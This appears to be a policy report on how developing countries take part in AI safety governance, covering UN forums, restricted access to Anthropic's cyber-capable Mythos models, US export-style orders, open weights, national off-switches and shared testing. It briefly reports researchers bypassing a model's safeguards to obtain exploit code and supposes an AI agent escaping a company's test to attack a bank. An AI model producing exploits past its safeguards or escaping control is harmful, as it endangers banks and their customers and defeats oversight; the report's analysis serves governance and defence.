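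The United Nations describes the Dialogue as a place to share practices and make national approaches more compatible, not a regulator. Charities and researchers can also try to influence its agenda. In its *Submission to the UN call for written input*, the Global Center on AI Governance asked for a theme on structural inequality, including market dominance and unequal access to AI between regions. It also asked for evidence of how well AI systems work in local conditions, and for procedures to withdraw tools that fail to respect people's rights. A health ministry could use this evidence when deciding whether to buy a chatbot, but the Dialogue cannot make developers provide it.

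Two days is also very little time. If all 193 member states spoke for five minutes each, their speeches would last 16 hours and leave almost no room for discussion. A first session can usefully introduce officials to one another, but most of the detailed work has to happen between sessions, when small delegations are least likely to have anyone available.

### China's World AI Cooperation Organisation

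China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the World AI Cooperation Organisation in July 2025 and suggested Shanghai as its headquarters. China is outside the network of AI safety institutes, so it has a reason to want an international body it can join without an American invitation.

Chen (2026), in *China AI summit hears Global South needs equal access*, reports from the World AI Conference in Shanghai that Beijing was courting the global South with training, infrastructure and a bid for more influence over the rules. Many developing countries would probably get more immediate use from the training and infrastructure than from a seat in a testing network, because they have no testers to take part in it.

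Some also like that China puts development before regulation. At the Shanghai conference, Nambaryn Enkhbayar, a former president of Mongolia, argued that governance should not begin with regulation, because countries first need a chance to take part in the AI economy. His argument is reasonable for licensing local start-ups, but less persuasive for a ministry's own checks on a chatbot it is about to buy.

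Whoever founds an organisation usually has the most influence over its first members, agenda and staff. The United States had this advantage in the network, and China would have it in the Shanghai organisation. It would be a good sign if a developing country could get the Shanghai organisation to examine a fault in a Chinese model and publish the findings. If members can discuss only the faults of American models, or no faults at all, they will have gained training and infrastructure but not much say over safety.

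### What the United States, China, India and African governments want

The United States prefers small technical groups to the UN. Its delegate told the General Assembly that the Panel and the Dialogue were a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", and that the UN should concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid instead of trying to regulate or stifle technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition. The objection is partly reasonable, because most frontier developers are American and bad international rules would hurt them far more than most of the governments voting for those rules. But it applies better to a regulator than to the Panel, which can only describe evidence. The United States had also let the resolution creating both bodies pass by consensus in August 2025.

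NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) states that the American institute takes part in the network to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". A government in Africa or Asia that trades heavily with China could fairly ask whether joining the network would mean taking a side, even though a test of whether a model can write attack code need not depend on anyone's values.

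China wants the UN at the centre of AI governance, with capacity building near the top of the agenda. Developing countries have asked for the same things, so China's position is more than propaganda. The position also suits China, because it has an equal vote and many friends at the UN, and its companies would like to sell AI systems and data centres to the countries it offers to train.

India wants access to AI for developing countries, a leading role in writing the rules and good relations with more than one bloc. It persuaded both the United States and China to endorse the New Delhi declaration. In November 2026, India, the United States and eight other partners in the Pax Silica group signed a declaration on protecting the supply of critical technologies amid competition with China, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains*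 (2026). India needs advanced chips, which American allies largely control, and it can accept help getting them while still asking for wider access on behalf of others. But smaller countries should not assume that India will always put their interests ahead of its own supply of chips.

African governments have no single position. Kenya has tried to join almost every forum. According to the journal InterMedia, Thigo was one of six Africans on the UN body that produced the count of 118 countries. Thigo blames "structural exclusion" for the South's absence from safety discussions, although Kenya's record shows that an active government can take part. Most other African states have neither Kenya's contacts nor a full-time technology envoy. African leaders' emphasis on development puts them closer to the Indian and Chinese agendas than to the American or British one.

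### Where a seat made a difference

Costa Rica is the best example of a developing country that shaped a mandate. With Spain, it led the negotiations on the resolution that created the UN Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue. At the UN, countries in this role write the drafts and look for compromises, so they have more influence over the wording than almost anyone else. Costa Rica has about five million people and no frontier AI company, but it had recently experienced what a cyberattack can do to a small state.

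In December 2025, Kenya also led the UN Environment Assembly to adopt what The Standard's *Kenya joins global elite shaping artificial intelligence rules* calls the first global resolution linking AI governance with environmental sustainability. The resolution concerns AI's effects on the planet, not whether models are safe to use, so it is better evidence of Kenya's diplomatic skill than of its influence over safety work.

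As host, India changed the subject of the AI summit series. A government that wanted the summits to stay focused on catastrophic risk might call this a loss for safety, and the declaration partly supports that view. But if India hadn't hosted, companies might not have promised benchmarks in more languages.

Endorsing a declaration can mean little. Fiji endorsed the New Delhi declaration, so it is no longer among the countries that have joined nothing. There is no sign that it changed the text, and it received no test results, access to models or promise of help. Fiji lost nothing by signing, and its officials may have made useful contacts. But counting endorsements gives Fiji's part in the declaration the same weight as India's.

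Costa Rica, Kenya and India all took part as hosts or drafters. For a small country, one such role is probably worth more than attending five meetings, particularly since the number of meetings keeps growing. Danish warns that scattered forums with overlapping agendas have sometimes pushed developing countries' priorities aside. CSIS said in 2024 that, among the network's own members, all these initiatives compete for the few officials who know the subject. If this is hard for France or Canada, a Pacific island country with two or three such officials has to choose which initiatives to join.

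Small countries can also speak through a group. In February, a Uruguayan diplomat made a statement on behalf of the Group of 77 and China, which required nothing of most members. But so many governments can agree only on broad wishes, such as fair inclusion. They are unlikely to agree on which languages a safety test should cover first, so Fiji would have to make the case for Fijian on its own or with a few neighbours that have the same problem.

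Influence over a UN text is also different from influence over a company. The United States lost the vote on the Panel by 117 to 2, but the result did not change American developers' legal obligations.

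## Who gets access to the most capable models

Anthropic chose who could use Claude Mythos Preview, which it announced on 7 April 2026, and the US government soon began to influence the choice. No international body had a say. Anthropic had a good safety reason to limit access. The model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, so a public release would have helped criminals as well as the engineers trying to stop them. But the organisations that received the model could repair their own systems first, and all the partners Anthropic named were American.

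### Project Glasswing

Mythos found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Many were "zero-day" flaws, which the software's makers don't know about, so no fix exists when an attacker first uses one.

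Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave access to the model to eleven named partners, including Microsoft, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 unnamed organisations that build or maintain critical software. They could use it to find and fix flaws in their code before attackers had similar models. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to groups that look after open-source software.

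Some rich countries had to wait too. Starling Insights, citing Reuters, reports that banking and regulatory sources in Europe at first knew of no European bank with access. British banks were due to get access in late April, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week* (2026), and Britain's AI Security Institute had already tested the model. By early June the EU had been offered access, and the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the world's financial system, had been promised a briefing. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) describes the rest of the world as excluded.

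In April, the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give about 70 more organisations access to Mythos, citing security and a shortage of computing power, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. Anthropic replied that computing power was not a constraint, according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026).

On 2 June, Anthropic gave about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries access to Mythos. Business Today (2026), citing the Financial Times, names 14 of the countries. Thirteen are rich and the other is India, which had lobbied for access. Outlook Business' *Why India Is Seeking Access to Anthropic’s Mythos Despite Security Concerns* reports that India's finance minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, had said officials were talking to Anthropic and the US government. The Free Press Journal reports that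 the Indian members include both public and private bodies, whose names remain secret.

No government, bank or utility from anywhere else in the global South appears on these lists. Kenya and Singapore are the only members of the international network of AI safety institutes without a reported place or offer, though they could be among the countries the Financial Times did not name. If Kenya is not among those countries, it is outside Glasswing despite being a member of the network.

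### Which systems the repairs protect

Fiji is not a member of Project Glasswing but still benefits from it, because when Microsoft or Apple repairs an operating system, the repair goes to customers everywhere. Anthropic chose the members it added in June partly for this reason. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This is a sensible way to protect many people with few places, but a bank or utility serving only Fiji or Barbados is unlikely to qualify, since the two countries together have about 1.2 million people.

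Many important systems in poor countries fall outside this protection. A tax agency's database or a mobile-money company's own code doesn't come from Microsoft, so somebody has to search it separately. FinDev Gateway's *FinDev Guide to Mythos* (2026), written for people who bring financial services to the poor, says it is unclear whether Glasswing's benefits will reach small banks, microfinance lenders and mobile-money operators. It cites a July 2024 attack on an Indian technology company that disrupted payments at nearly 300 small institutions.

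The Indian case also suggests a simple remedy. Anthropic could have helped nearly 300 of these banks at once by admitting the one company they all relied on. It already admits suppliers of widely used software, so it would only need to lower the threshold for suppliers to banks that serve poor people.

Security updates can also make things worse for anyone who is slow to install them. Once a company publishes an update, attackers can compare the old and new versions of the program to find the flaw it fixed. By June, Glasswing's members had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, and Anthropic thought the bottleneck had moved from finding flaws to checking, reporting and fixing them. A ministry with one overworked administrator could face many urgent updates at once, each of which also helps criminals find the flaw it fixes. The International Monetary Fund warned in May that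 developing countries may be "disproportionately exposed" to attackers who look for weak defences, according to Dawn's *IMF warns of ‘inevitable’ AI cyber threats*.

The head start was also short. In June, Anthropic expected that many other companies would have similar models within 6 to 12 months, and that some might release them without safeguards. Modern Diplomacy's *Claude Mythos and the Global South’s AI Governance Dilemma* (2026) argues that selective release decides who gets time to prepare. This is right for software that a country wrote itself. A small bank probably needs the time more than JPMorganChase, because it has fewer engineers to make the repairs.

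### The American restrictions of June 2026

On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to Glasswing partners. Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using either version, wherever they lived. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains that the order also covered the company's own foreign employees.

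Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former White House cyber official, thought the shutdown would cut short defenders' early experiments, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*.

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) states that less capable models, including Kimi K2.7 from a Chinese company, could do the same. If so, the order denied Indian engineers an American product without keeping this ability from anyone. Anthropic has an interest in playing down a fault in its own model, but it also reports that the American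 government's testers judged both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

The table shows who gained or lost access at each step.

| Date in 2026 | Decision | Effect in the global South |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Mythos Preview goes to about 50 organisations | No known member |
| 2 June | Anthropic adds about 150 organisations | Some unnamed Indian bodies join |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to partners | The public can use Fable 5 |
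| 12 June | The US bars foreign nationals from both new models | Everyone loses both |
| 26 June | The US lets selected American organisations have Mythos 5 back | None |
| 30 June | The US lifts the controls | Fable 5 returns the next day |
| 6 October | Anthropic expands its verification programme for security teams | Security teams can apply for access |

More than 100 American companies and agencies got Mythos back before anyone else, according to Fortune (2026). On 30 June, Anthropic was still working with the government on access for foreign partners and gave no date for it. (The Indian members may have kept the older Mythos Preview throughout, because the order covered only the two newer models.)

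*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, kept the power to reimpose the controls. Foreign customers had no part in this agreement. The government's efforts to limit access went beyond the June order concerning Anthropic. OpenAI also limited its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the government's request.

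Future restrictions could be easier to impose. Under the June order, everyone lost access, including Americans, which was presumably a reason to end it quickly. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advises companies to consider whether they need ways to check users' nationality. With such checks, a government could exclude only foreigners. The House of Representatives has also passed a bill that would extend export controls to technology that people use over the internet, according to TechRepublic's *India’s Sovereign AI Push Runs Into US Model Access Limits*.

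### How India and others reacted

India uses Claude more than any country except the United States, accounting for 5.8% of use on Claude.ai, The Wire reports. Aakrit Vaish, founder of an Indian AI investment platform, said the order should change how Indians think about "sovereign AI", meaning AI that a country controls itself.

According to Outlook Business, some Indian business leaders wanted the country to build its own frontier models, while Nandan Nilekani, a co-founder of Infosys, and N. Chandrasekaran, the chairman of the Tata group, preferred to concentrate on applications. Chandrasekaran has an interest in the second approach, because Tata's software company had just formed a partnership with Anthropic. Still, a business can reduce its risk by building applications that work with several models, which costs far less than training a rival to Claude.

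The order treated rich allies no better than India. Some European lawmakers called Washington's power a "kill switch" and wanted the EU to become less dependent on American AI. Nine days before the order, a Chatham House author had warned that siding with a superpower does not guarantee access to the best models in a crisis. The author proposed that middle powers instead share information about threats, send response teams across borders and negotiate with AI companies as a bloc.

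The warning proved correct almost immediately. The proposal to negotiate as a bloc is less convincing, because an American company has to obey the US government even if many foreign customers object. Sharing information and response teams would still help, since countries can do both without access to the model.

### Applying for access since October

Anthropic now lets security teams apply for three tiers of access to advanced cyber capabilities, and has moved Glasswing's members into one of them. This is fairer than choosing partners by invitation, because a bank in Nairobi can apply. But Anthropic still decides who qualifies, and it could again have to obey a US order.

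Price has become less of an obstacle. Mythos Preview cost $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens after the free credits ran out. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists prices from $8 and $40 for the current version. Searching the bank's software with 100 million input tokens and 10 million output tokens would have cost $3,750 at the old prices and would cost $1,200 now. The bank would pay much more for engineers to fix what the model finds.

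The data terms may bother a central bank more. By default, Anthropic keeps Mythos users' data for 30 days to look for misuse. This is reasonable for a dangerous model, but the data could include a list of the bank's unfixed security flaws. Anthropic plans a system that monitors for misuse while leaving the data on the customer's infrastructure.

A bank that doesn't pass the vetting can still use the public version, Fable 5.2. It uses the same underlying model, but its safeguards block or limit work in risky areas, which can include legitimate searches for flaws.

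### What open-weight models offer

An open-weight model avoids many of these problems because the user has a copy. In its July report, the United Nations Scientific Panel observed that most countries depend on AI systems they cannot build, inspect, audit or fully adapt. Anyone with the staff and chips can inspect, audit and adapt an open-weight model, but having one doesn't help a country build a frontier model from scratch.

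| | Closed model on the developer's servers | Open-weight model on local machines |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | As deep as the developer allows | As deep as local skills and chips allow |
| Private data | Usually goes to the developer | Can stay in the building |
| Cut-off | The developer or its government can end access | Nobody can take back the copy |
| Safeguards | Only the developer can change them | Anyone can strengthen or remove them |
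| Misuse | The developer can watch for it and ban accounts | Only whoever runs the machine can see it |

Using a downloadable model for a clinic chatbot has substantial advantages for a health ministry. The ministry can test one fixed version, keep patients' records in the country and continue using the model after a dispute between the US government and the developer. It will miss later improvements if the developer stops publishing them. To be fully safe from a cut-off, the ministry also needs its own machines, because a government could still restrict access to rented foreign servers.

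An essay Brookings published in early 2025 gives a less optimistic view of what open access does for African safety researchers. The essay counts even models that people can use only through a developer's servers as "open access". Its complaint that developers alone decide who gets access therefore applies mostly to closed models. Sienka Dounia, a researcher in the ILINA programme, said that requests for access meet with scepticism.

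The essay's other main objection, that computing power is scarce, does apply to open weights. In a survey of African data scientists, only 1% had graphics processors on site and 4% paid to rent them. The other 95% used ordinary laptops or free online services with tight limits. According to the essay, renters could usually afford at most about $1,000 a month, which buys roughly two hours a day on one old chip. That is almost $17 an hour, several times the usual price, so the figure may refer to a server with several chips. Sub-Saharan Africa also has an average of 87 blackouts a year.

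Brookings published the essay when the United States was about to require licences for exporting the weights of the largest closed models. The rule would have exempted 18 allies, none of them African, but the US government withdrew it in May 2025, before it took effect. The order of June 2026 was shorter but harsher, since it exempted no allies.

The essay proposes that African researchers become so good at something developers need, such as testing in many languages, that developers offer them access in return. This could work for a few specialists, but it would not help a hospital or a bank, which needs to use the model and has no research to trade.

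### The safety case against open weights

Anyone can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model and run it where no company can watch for misuse or ban the user. If the model turns out to be dangerous, its developer can't recall it, because other people already have copies.

These dangers are serious for a model with the abilities of Mythos, though they matter little for one that only summarises clinic notes. If a company published the weights of a model like Mythos, a bank in Dhaka could search its own code for flaws without asking anyone, but every criminal who wanted to rob the bank could use the model to look for them too. The bank would have to fix every serious flaw, because a criminal would need only one. A bank with many engineers might end up safer, but one with few probably would not. Countries that Anthropic left out of Glasswing could therefore lose more from an open release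 than Glasswing's members would, even though they have the best reason to resent the restriction.

The better argument for openness is that a developer could restrict a model only at first, use that time to repair widely used software and help organisations with weak defences, and then allow wider access. The delay protects poorer countries only if someone uses it to repair their systems too. Otherwise, their banks face the same attacks a few months later, when richer targets have become harder to hit.

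The strongest restrictions also stop working once another company publishes a comparable model. A ministry should not plan its defences assuming that Anthropic or the US government can keep these abilities from attackers for long.

### A national off-switch

*UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (allAfrica, 2026) reports that at the Bridgetown summit, Mottley agreed that Barbados should have a "kill switch" to cut off a frontier developer's models in an emergency, and said it had to be "a condition of the sale". She also agreed that a developer should pay if its AI agent hacked a Barbadian bank. The requirements for a switch would depend on what the government wants to stop.

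The government's own systems are the easiest to turn off. A ministry can send all its messages to a model through one server that it controls, and close that server in an emergency. If the system is an agent that can move money or change records, staff must also cancel its passwords and deal with unfinished jobs, such as a payroll that has paid only half the teachers. The ministry also needs another way to do the work, and should practise using it. Otherwise officials will hesitate to turn off a faulty system because clinics can't function without it.

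Stopping everyone in Barbados from using a model is harder. The developer can block internet addresses in the country, which is easier than checking nationality, but people can get around this with a virtual private network. Many people also use models unknowingly, through apps that connect from a server abroad, such as in Miami. To block them, the developer would have to require app makers to pass on each user's country and enforce the block. The government could instead order local internet providers to block the service without the developer's agreement, but virtual private networks and apps would still provide access.

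Neither switch would stop an attack from abroad. A criminal in another country, or an agent that escapes from a company's test, does not need Barbados's subscription to attack a Barbadian bank. The bank would need the developer to find and stop the responsible account or agent within minutes. For that, Barbados needs a contact at the company who answers at any hour and a promise that the company will act on a credible warning, though even these would fail against an open-weight model.

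A purchase contract can settle much of this for the government's own systems. It should name the officials who may order a stop, set a deadline of minutes or hours for carrying it out, and rule out any penalty for ordering one. It should also require the supplier to bind its subcontractors to the same terms and keep logs of what an agent did. Without logs, Barbados would struggle to prove that a particular company's agent had robbed its bank, and a compensation clause would be of little use.

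A contract gives a buyer less protection when the supplier's government orders the cut-off. Anthropic obeyed the order of 12 June the same day, and a clause in a foreign customer's contract would not have let it refuse. A buyer could reasonably ask for prompt notice, a refund and help moving its data to another model.

Barbados, with fewer than 300,000 people, has little power to insist on contract terms with AI suppliers. It could buy jointly with its Caribbean neighbours, or copy terms that a larger customer has already won. In a message to the summit, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, proposed that companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call for AI Security before they can enter a market. Developers would take a threat of exclusion seriously if it came from the EU. If European buyers made a right to switch off AI systems part of their standard contracts, suppliers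 would find it harder to deny Barbados the same clause.

A government could also misuse a nationwide switch. Uganda shut down the internet during its election in January 2021, and a ruler who wanted to silence critics might block chatbots too. Anthropic argued in June that a government should be able to block unsafe AI, but only through a fair and transparent legal process based on technical facts. Barbados could hold itself to the same standard by requiring ministers to publish their reasons and making each order lapse after a few days unless a judge extends it.

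## Safety institutes, research networks and shared testing

Countries can use safety testing done by others, much as Barbados could copy contract terms that a larger customer has already won. The table compares seven ways to share testing, most of which already exist in some form.

| Arrangement | What countries share | Who does the work | Main cost | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National institute | Published methods and results | Its own staff, or universities it pays | Salaries | It has a name but no testers |
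| Regional institute | A team and a budget | One team for many countries | Salaries, and years of negotiation | Members disagree or don't pay |
| Research network | Methods and local evidence | Universities and charities | Project funding | Work stops when the money does |
| Staff exchange | Practical skill | The visitor and the host's staff | Time away from the home team | The visitor takes a job abroad |
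| Free software | Code and ready-made tests | Whoever downloads it | Staff time and tokens | Nobody has time to use it |
| Division of labour | Results for one language or subject | A different team for each | Coordination | One team's mistake reaches everyone |
| Reliance | Full test reports | An outside tester and a small local team | Local checks | The outside test missed a local danger |

### India's institute

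IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (2025) describes India's safety institute as a hub inside the government's IndiaAI Mission, with universities, research bodies and companies as spokes that take on projects. This design is cheap because the government doesn't have to build laboratories or persuade scientists to leave their jobs.

The institute's project budget is tiny. *Impact of Emergence of Artificial Intelligence and Related Issues* (2026), a report to India's parliament by the Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology, breaks down the mission's five-year budget of 103.7 billion rupees. "Safe and Trusted AI", the part that pays for the institute's projects, gets 205 million rupees, or 0.2% of the total. That is a little over $2 million, or less than $500,000 a year, whereas the British institute received $65 million in 2025. The mission set aside five times as much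 for overheads and contingencies as for safety. The comparison with Britain is somewhat unfair, because Indian universities already pay their professors and the mission subsidises computing separately, but the safety money would still not pay for many full-time testers.

So far the programme has mostly produced research projects. In December 2024, the government told the Rajya Sabha (2024), India's upper house, that its selected projects covered topics such as bias, privacy, tools for auditing algorithms and "machine unlearning", which means removing the effect of particular data from a trained model. There were 13 projects by July 2026. Ease My Prep, an Indian exam-preparation site that summarises government releases, names seven of them. Three detect deepfakes or forged recordings, which is useful because India has a serious fraud problem. None of the seven appears to test a frontier model.

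It is unclear whether the institute formally exists. In March 2026, the government magazine New India Samachar (2026) described it as already operating. In July, a minister told parliament that the government was still establishing it, according to ANI's *India Approves 58 AI Centres of Excellence, 543 Data Labs* (2026). In October, the IndiaAI Mission's chief operating officer, Sudeep Shrivastava, said that more projects would follow the institute's "formal constitution", according to Business Standard's *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks* (2026). An opinion piece that month, Hindustan Times' *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026), assumed that India did not have one. The January 2025 launch is therefore best understood as the start of a funding programme.

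Mayank Vatsa, a professor at IIT Jodhpur, complained in October that India had not produced "a single AI safety benchmark". His complaint is too harsh on Indian researchers, since the group Tattle wrote test prompts in Hindi, but it is a fairer criticism of the government's programme.

The hub-and-spoke model works well for funding research, but it is poorly suited to testing a new model when a developer offers a week of access, because professors have classes to teach and none of them is employed to run tests at short notice. India could fix this by adding perhaps ten full-time evaluators at the hub. At $50,000 each, they would cost $500,000 a year, which would double the safety budget and still leave it at about 0.4% of the mission's spending.

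### The proposal for an African institute

Few African countries could pay for even a small national institute, which is one reason to share one. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*, which also contains the survey of African countries' work on AI safety, proposes a five-point plan:

1. Base AI policy on human rights, particularly those of the people most vulnerable to economic harm.
2. Establish an African AI Safety Institute.
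3. Teach people about AI through schools, free online courses and public campaigns.
4. Build an early warning system for deepfakes and disinformation, with tests in at least 25 African languages.
5. Hold an annual African Union forum on AI safety and security, with an initial mandate of at least ten years.

The institute would test AI models developed in Africa, study risks on the continent, build tools to detect them and advise governments. It would also seek enough computing power to evaluate frontier models. Since most of the AI that Africans use comes from abroad, it should probably prioritize testing imported products over local models. Frontier evaluations can wait, because other institutes already do them.

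The language tests would be the part of the plan most useful to other countries, which could reuse the questions. At the rate in the clinic example, grading one model in 25 languages would take one person a little more than a year, and writing good questions would take longer.

The early warning system is riskier. It would scan social media, messages and radio for false or inflammatory content, and a government could also use it to find its critics. The paper cites a report that Nigeria's government wanted access to Twitter's systems so it could delete posts it disliked. An institute that answers to governments should not run such a system without strong legal limits.

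The plan doesn't include a cost estimate. An institute with 20 staff, at a total cost of $75,000 each per year, would need $1.5 million a year, or about $27,000 from each of the African Union's 55 members if split equally. Almost any government could afford that, but getting them to agree would be harder. The African Union adopted a treaty for an African Medicines Agency in February 2019, and the agency got its first director-general only in 2025. If an AI institute took that long to set up, several more generations of models would be released before it opened.

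A few governments could start much sooner than a treaty body could by paying for a joint team at an existing university and letting other governments join later. The team would have less authority, but it could publish test results in its first year.

### The Global South AI Safety Research Network

Researchers have begun to organise without waiting for governments. At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, five organisations launched the Global South AI Safety Research Network, which its speakers called the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI. According to Digital Watch, the founders were Digital Futures Lab in India, the responsible AI centre at IIT Madras, the Global Center on AI Governance in South Africa, ITS Rio in Brazil and the International Innovation Corps. Other groups from Asia, Africa and Latin America joined.

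The network announced five projects for its first year:

- tests of how well models work in many languages
- a classification of the harms AI does to women and girls, for use in reporting incidents
- guidelines for governments that buy AI
- better evaluation methods, including ways to study AI's effects on jobs
- an evaluation of whether AI tools give doctors and other health workers what they need

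Members can contribute knowledge that a foreign laboratory would struggle to get. At the launch, Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation gave the example of a pregnant woman whose waters have broken and who needs urgent care. In some African languages, the phrase for waters breaking translates literally as "thrown away water", so a chatbot that translates word for word could miss the emergency. A midwife in Malawi would be more likely to think of testing for this than a tester in London.

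Unlike the international network of AI safety institutes, the network also doesn't need an invitation from a government, but it has no official powers. Its members can test publicly available products and open-weight models, but they need a developer's permission to test anything else. Amir Banifatemi, of the technology company Cognizant, said at the launch that for companies "there is no penalty of not being safe". The purchasing guidelines could create a modest penalty if ministries adopted them, because unsafe products would lose contracts.

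Natasha Crampton of Microsoft raised the problem of scale. Careful work with local communities takes time, and testers would have to repeat it across thousands of languages as models change. Masakhane, a research group that works on African languages, covers about 50 of the more than 2,000 on the continent. The network could publish its methods in enough detail for others to repeat them in other languages, though it can't solve the problem by itself.

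### Staff exchanges and free software

Much of what a good evaluator knows is hard to write down, such as when a surprising score probably means the test is broken. People learn this fastest by working beside someone experienced. Britain and the United States agreed in 2024 to exchange personnel between their institutes, according to *AI Safety Institutes*, a post on the OECD's AI website. The post also suggests sending experts to developing countries, where few people have the skills to assess the latest systems.

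A very small team usually benefits more from hosting a visiting expert than from sending one of its own people abroad. If a team of five sends one person abroad for six months, it loses a tenth of its staff time for the year, and it may lose the person for good if the host offers a job. A visiting expert can train all five at once and work on the team's own problems. But the visitor can't bring confidential results or access to unreleased models.

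Dias describes short courses in Indonesia, where AI Safety Asia taught AI governance to directors for two days and to the managers who carry out policy for four. That is enough time to teach an official what to ask a supplier, but not how to run an evaluation.

Software is the easiest thing to share. With Inspect, a testing tool from Britain's AI Security Institute, a tester supplies a set of questions, a procedure for putting them to the model, and a rule for scoring the answers. Inspect then runs the test and logs every prompt, answer and score. If testers in Kenya write a test of Kiswahili medical advice in Inspect, testers in Tanzania can run it on a different chatbot without rewriting it, and can read the Kenyan logs to check whether the scoring was sensible.

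Testers can use several other tools without paying a licence fee. Singapore's AI Verify Foundation offers Project Moonshot, and Anthropic offers Petri, in which one AI model holds test conversations with another and a third grades them. The OECD keeps a catalogue of tests and measures. Even with these tools, people have to check the grading, especially in a language such as Hausa.

### Dividing tests by language and subject

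*AI Safety Institutes* suggests that countries could specialise by region or by theme. Suppose eight countries each want to test a popular chatbot in the same ten languages. If all eight run the full clinic test, people will spend about 7,000 hours in total on grading. If the countries divide the languages among themselves and a second team regrades a tenth of the answers, the total will be under 1,000 hours.

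Dividing the work by language makes sense because many languages cross borders. Tanzania, Kenya, Uganda and the Democratic Republic of Congo all have large numbers of Kiswahili speakers, and Nigeria could test Hausa on behalf of Niger. The results would still need some local adjustment, because slang, laws and the names of emergency services differ between Nairobi and Dar es Salaam.

In a joint testing exercise, teams from the international network of AI safety institutes took responsibility for different languages. AI Singapore has built SEA-HELM, a test that covers several Southeast Asian languages. Languages that no institute supports are the most likely to go untested, so a regional body would need to assign them to someone and pay for the work.

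Specialising by subject is also efficient, but rich countries could easily end up testing for biological weapons and cyberattack risks while poorer ones supply translations. Poorer countries might be just as well protected, but they would learn less and have little influence over how testers interpret the most serious results. The agent tests showed signs of this, since Kenya wrote the fraud tasks but Singapore ran them. A simple remedy would be for every team that writes a test to help run it and grade the answers.

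### How medicines regulators rely on one another

Reliance goes further than dividing up new tests. Under this approach, a regulator gives significant weight to another body's assessment, adds its own local checks and then makes its own decision. Medicines regulators do this routinely, because few poor countries can inspect a factory on another continent.

The World Health Organization (WHO) has run a prequalification programme for medicines since 2001. It works in five steps:

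1. A manufacturer volunteers a product and sends WHO its evidence on quality, safety and effectiveness.
2. Assessors review the evidence. Many of them come from national regulators, including those of developing countries.
3. Inspectors check the factory and, where necessary, the organisation that ran the trials.
4. WHO puts a successful product on a public list. It continues to monitor the product and can remove it.
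5. National regulators can get WHO's confidential reports if the manufacturer agrees. They then aim to decide within 90 days whether to allow the product.

In the last step, the national regulator only has to confirm that the product is the same one WHO assessed and that it suits local conditions. A medicine that passes in Europe might spoil faster in a hot, humid country, so regulators ask for evidence that it will keep in their climate. Similarly, AI safeguards can work in English but fail in Yoruba.

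WHO can't force manufacturers to apply, but they do because large buyers, such as UNICEF and the Global Fund, generally want approval from WHO or a trusted regulator before they buy. This is encouraging for AI testing because it shows that a testing body without legal powers can get access to confidential data if enough customers insist on its approval.

AI has no equivalent of WHO's list. Institutes often publish only a summary of their findings, but a relying country needs the full report. AI models also change more often than medicines do. A reliance agreement for AI would therefore have to identify the model's exact version and settings, let the relying government read the full report in confidence, and require the developer to announce any change that could affect the result.

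Prequalification covers only the kinds of medicine WHO invites, such as those for HIV, tuberculosis and malaria. In 2022, about 70 children in The Gambia died of kidney injury that investigators linked to contaminated cough syrups from India. The syrups were not on WHO's list, and The Gambia had no laboratory that could test them. Relying on shared AI tests would leave similar gaps, because the tests would not cover systems such as the software a country uses to score its own citizens for welfare.

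### What five evaluators should test themselves

A hypothetical country of 20 million people has five main languages and a team of five evaluators. Each evaluator works 1,600 hours a year, which gives the team 8,000 hours. The table shows one reasonable way to divide them. The hours for each task are rough guesses, but they show how quickly the team's time is used up.

| Subject | What the team does | Hours |
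|---|---|---|
| Frontier models' ability to help with weapons or advanced cyberattacks | Accepts results from foreign institutes and reads the reports | 300 |
| Safeguards against fraud and abuse in popular chatbots | Accepts the English results and tests the five local languages | 1,200 |
| Two chatbots that ministries want to buy | Tests them fully, and again after major updates | 2,000 |
| One welfare or credit score | Audits it using the ministry's or lender's records | 1,500 |
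| Reports of harm from AI systems already in use | Investigates them | 1,000 |
| Training, management and advice on contracts | Does it all itself, with occasional visiting experts | 2,000 |

Clinicians and other native speakers would do most of the grading. Grading two medical chatbots in five languages, with 1,055 prompts per language, would take them about 880 hours, on top of the team's own time.

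The team should accept the weapons results because it lacks the specialists to improve on them and could not make the developer fix a problem. It should test the welfare score itself, because nobody abroad will, the records are in the capital, and the government can change the system as soon as the team finds a fault.

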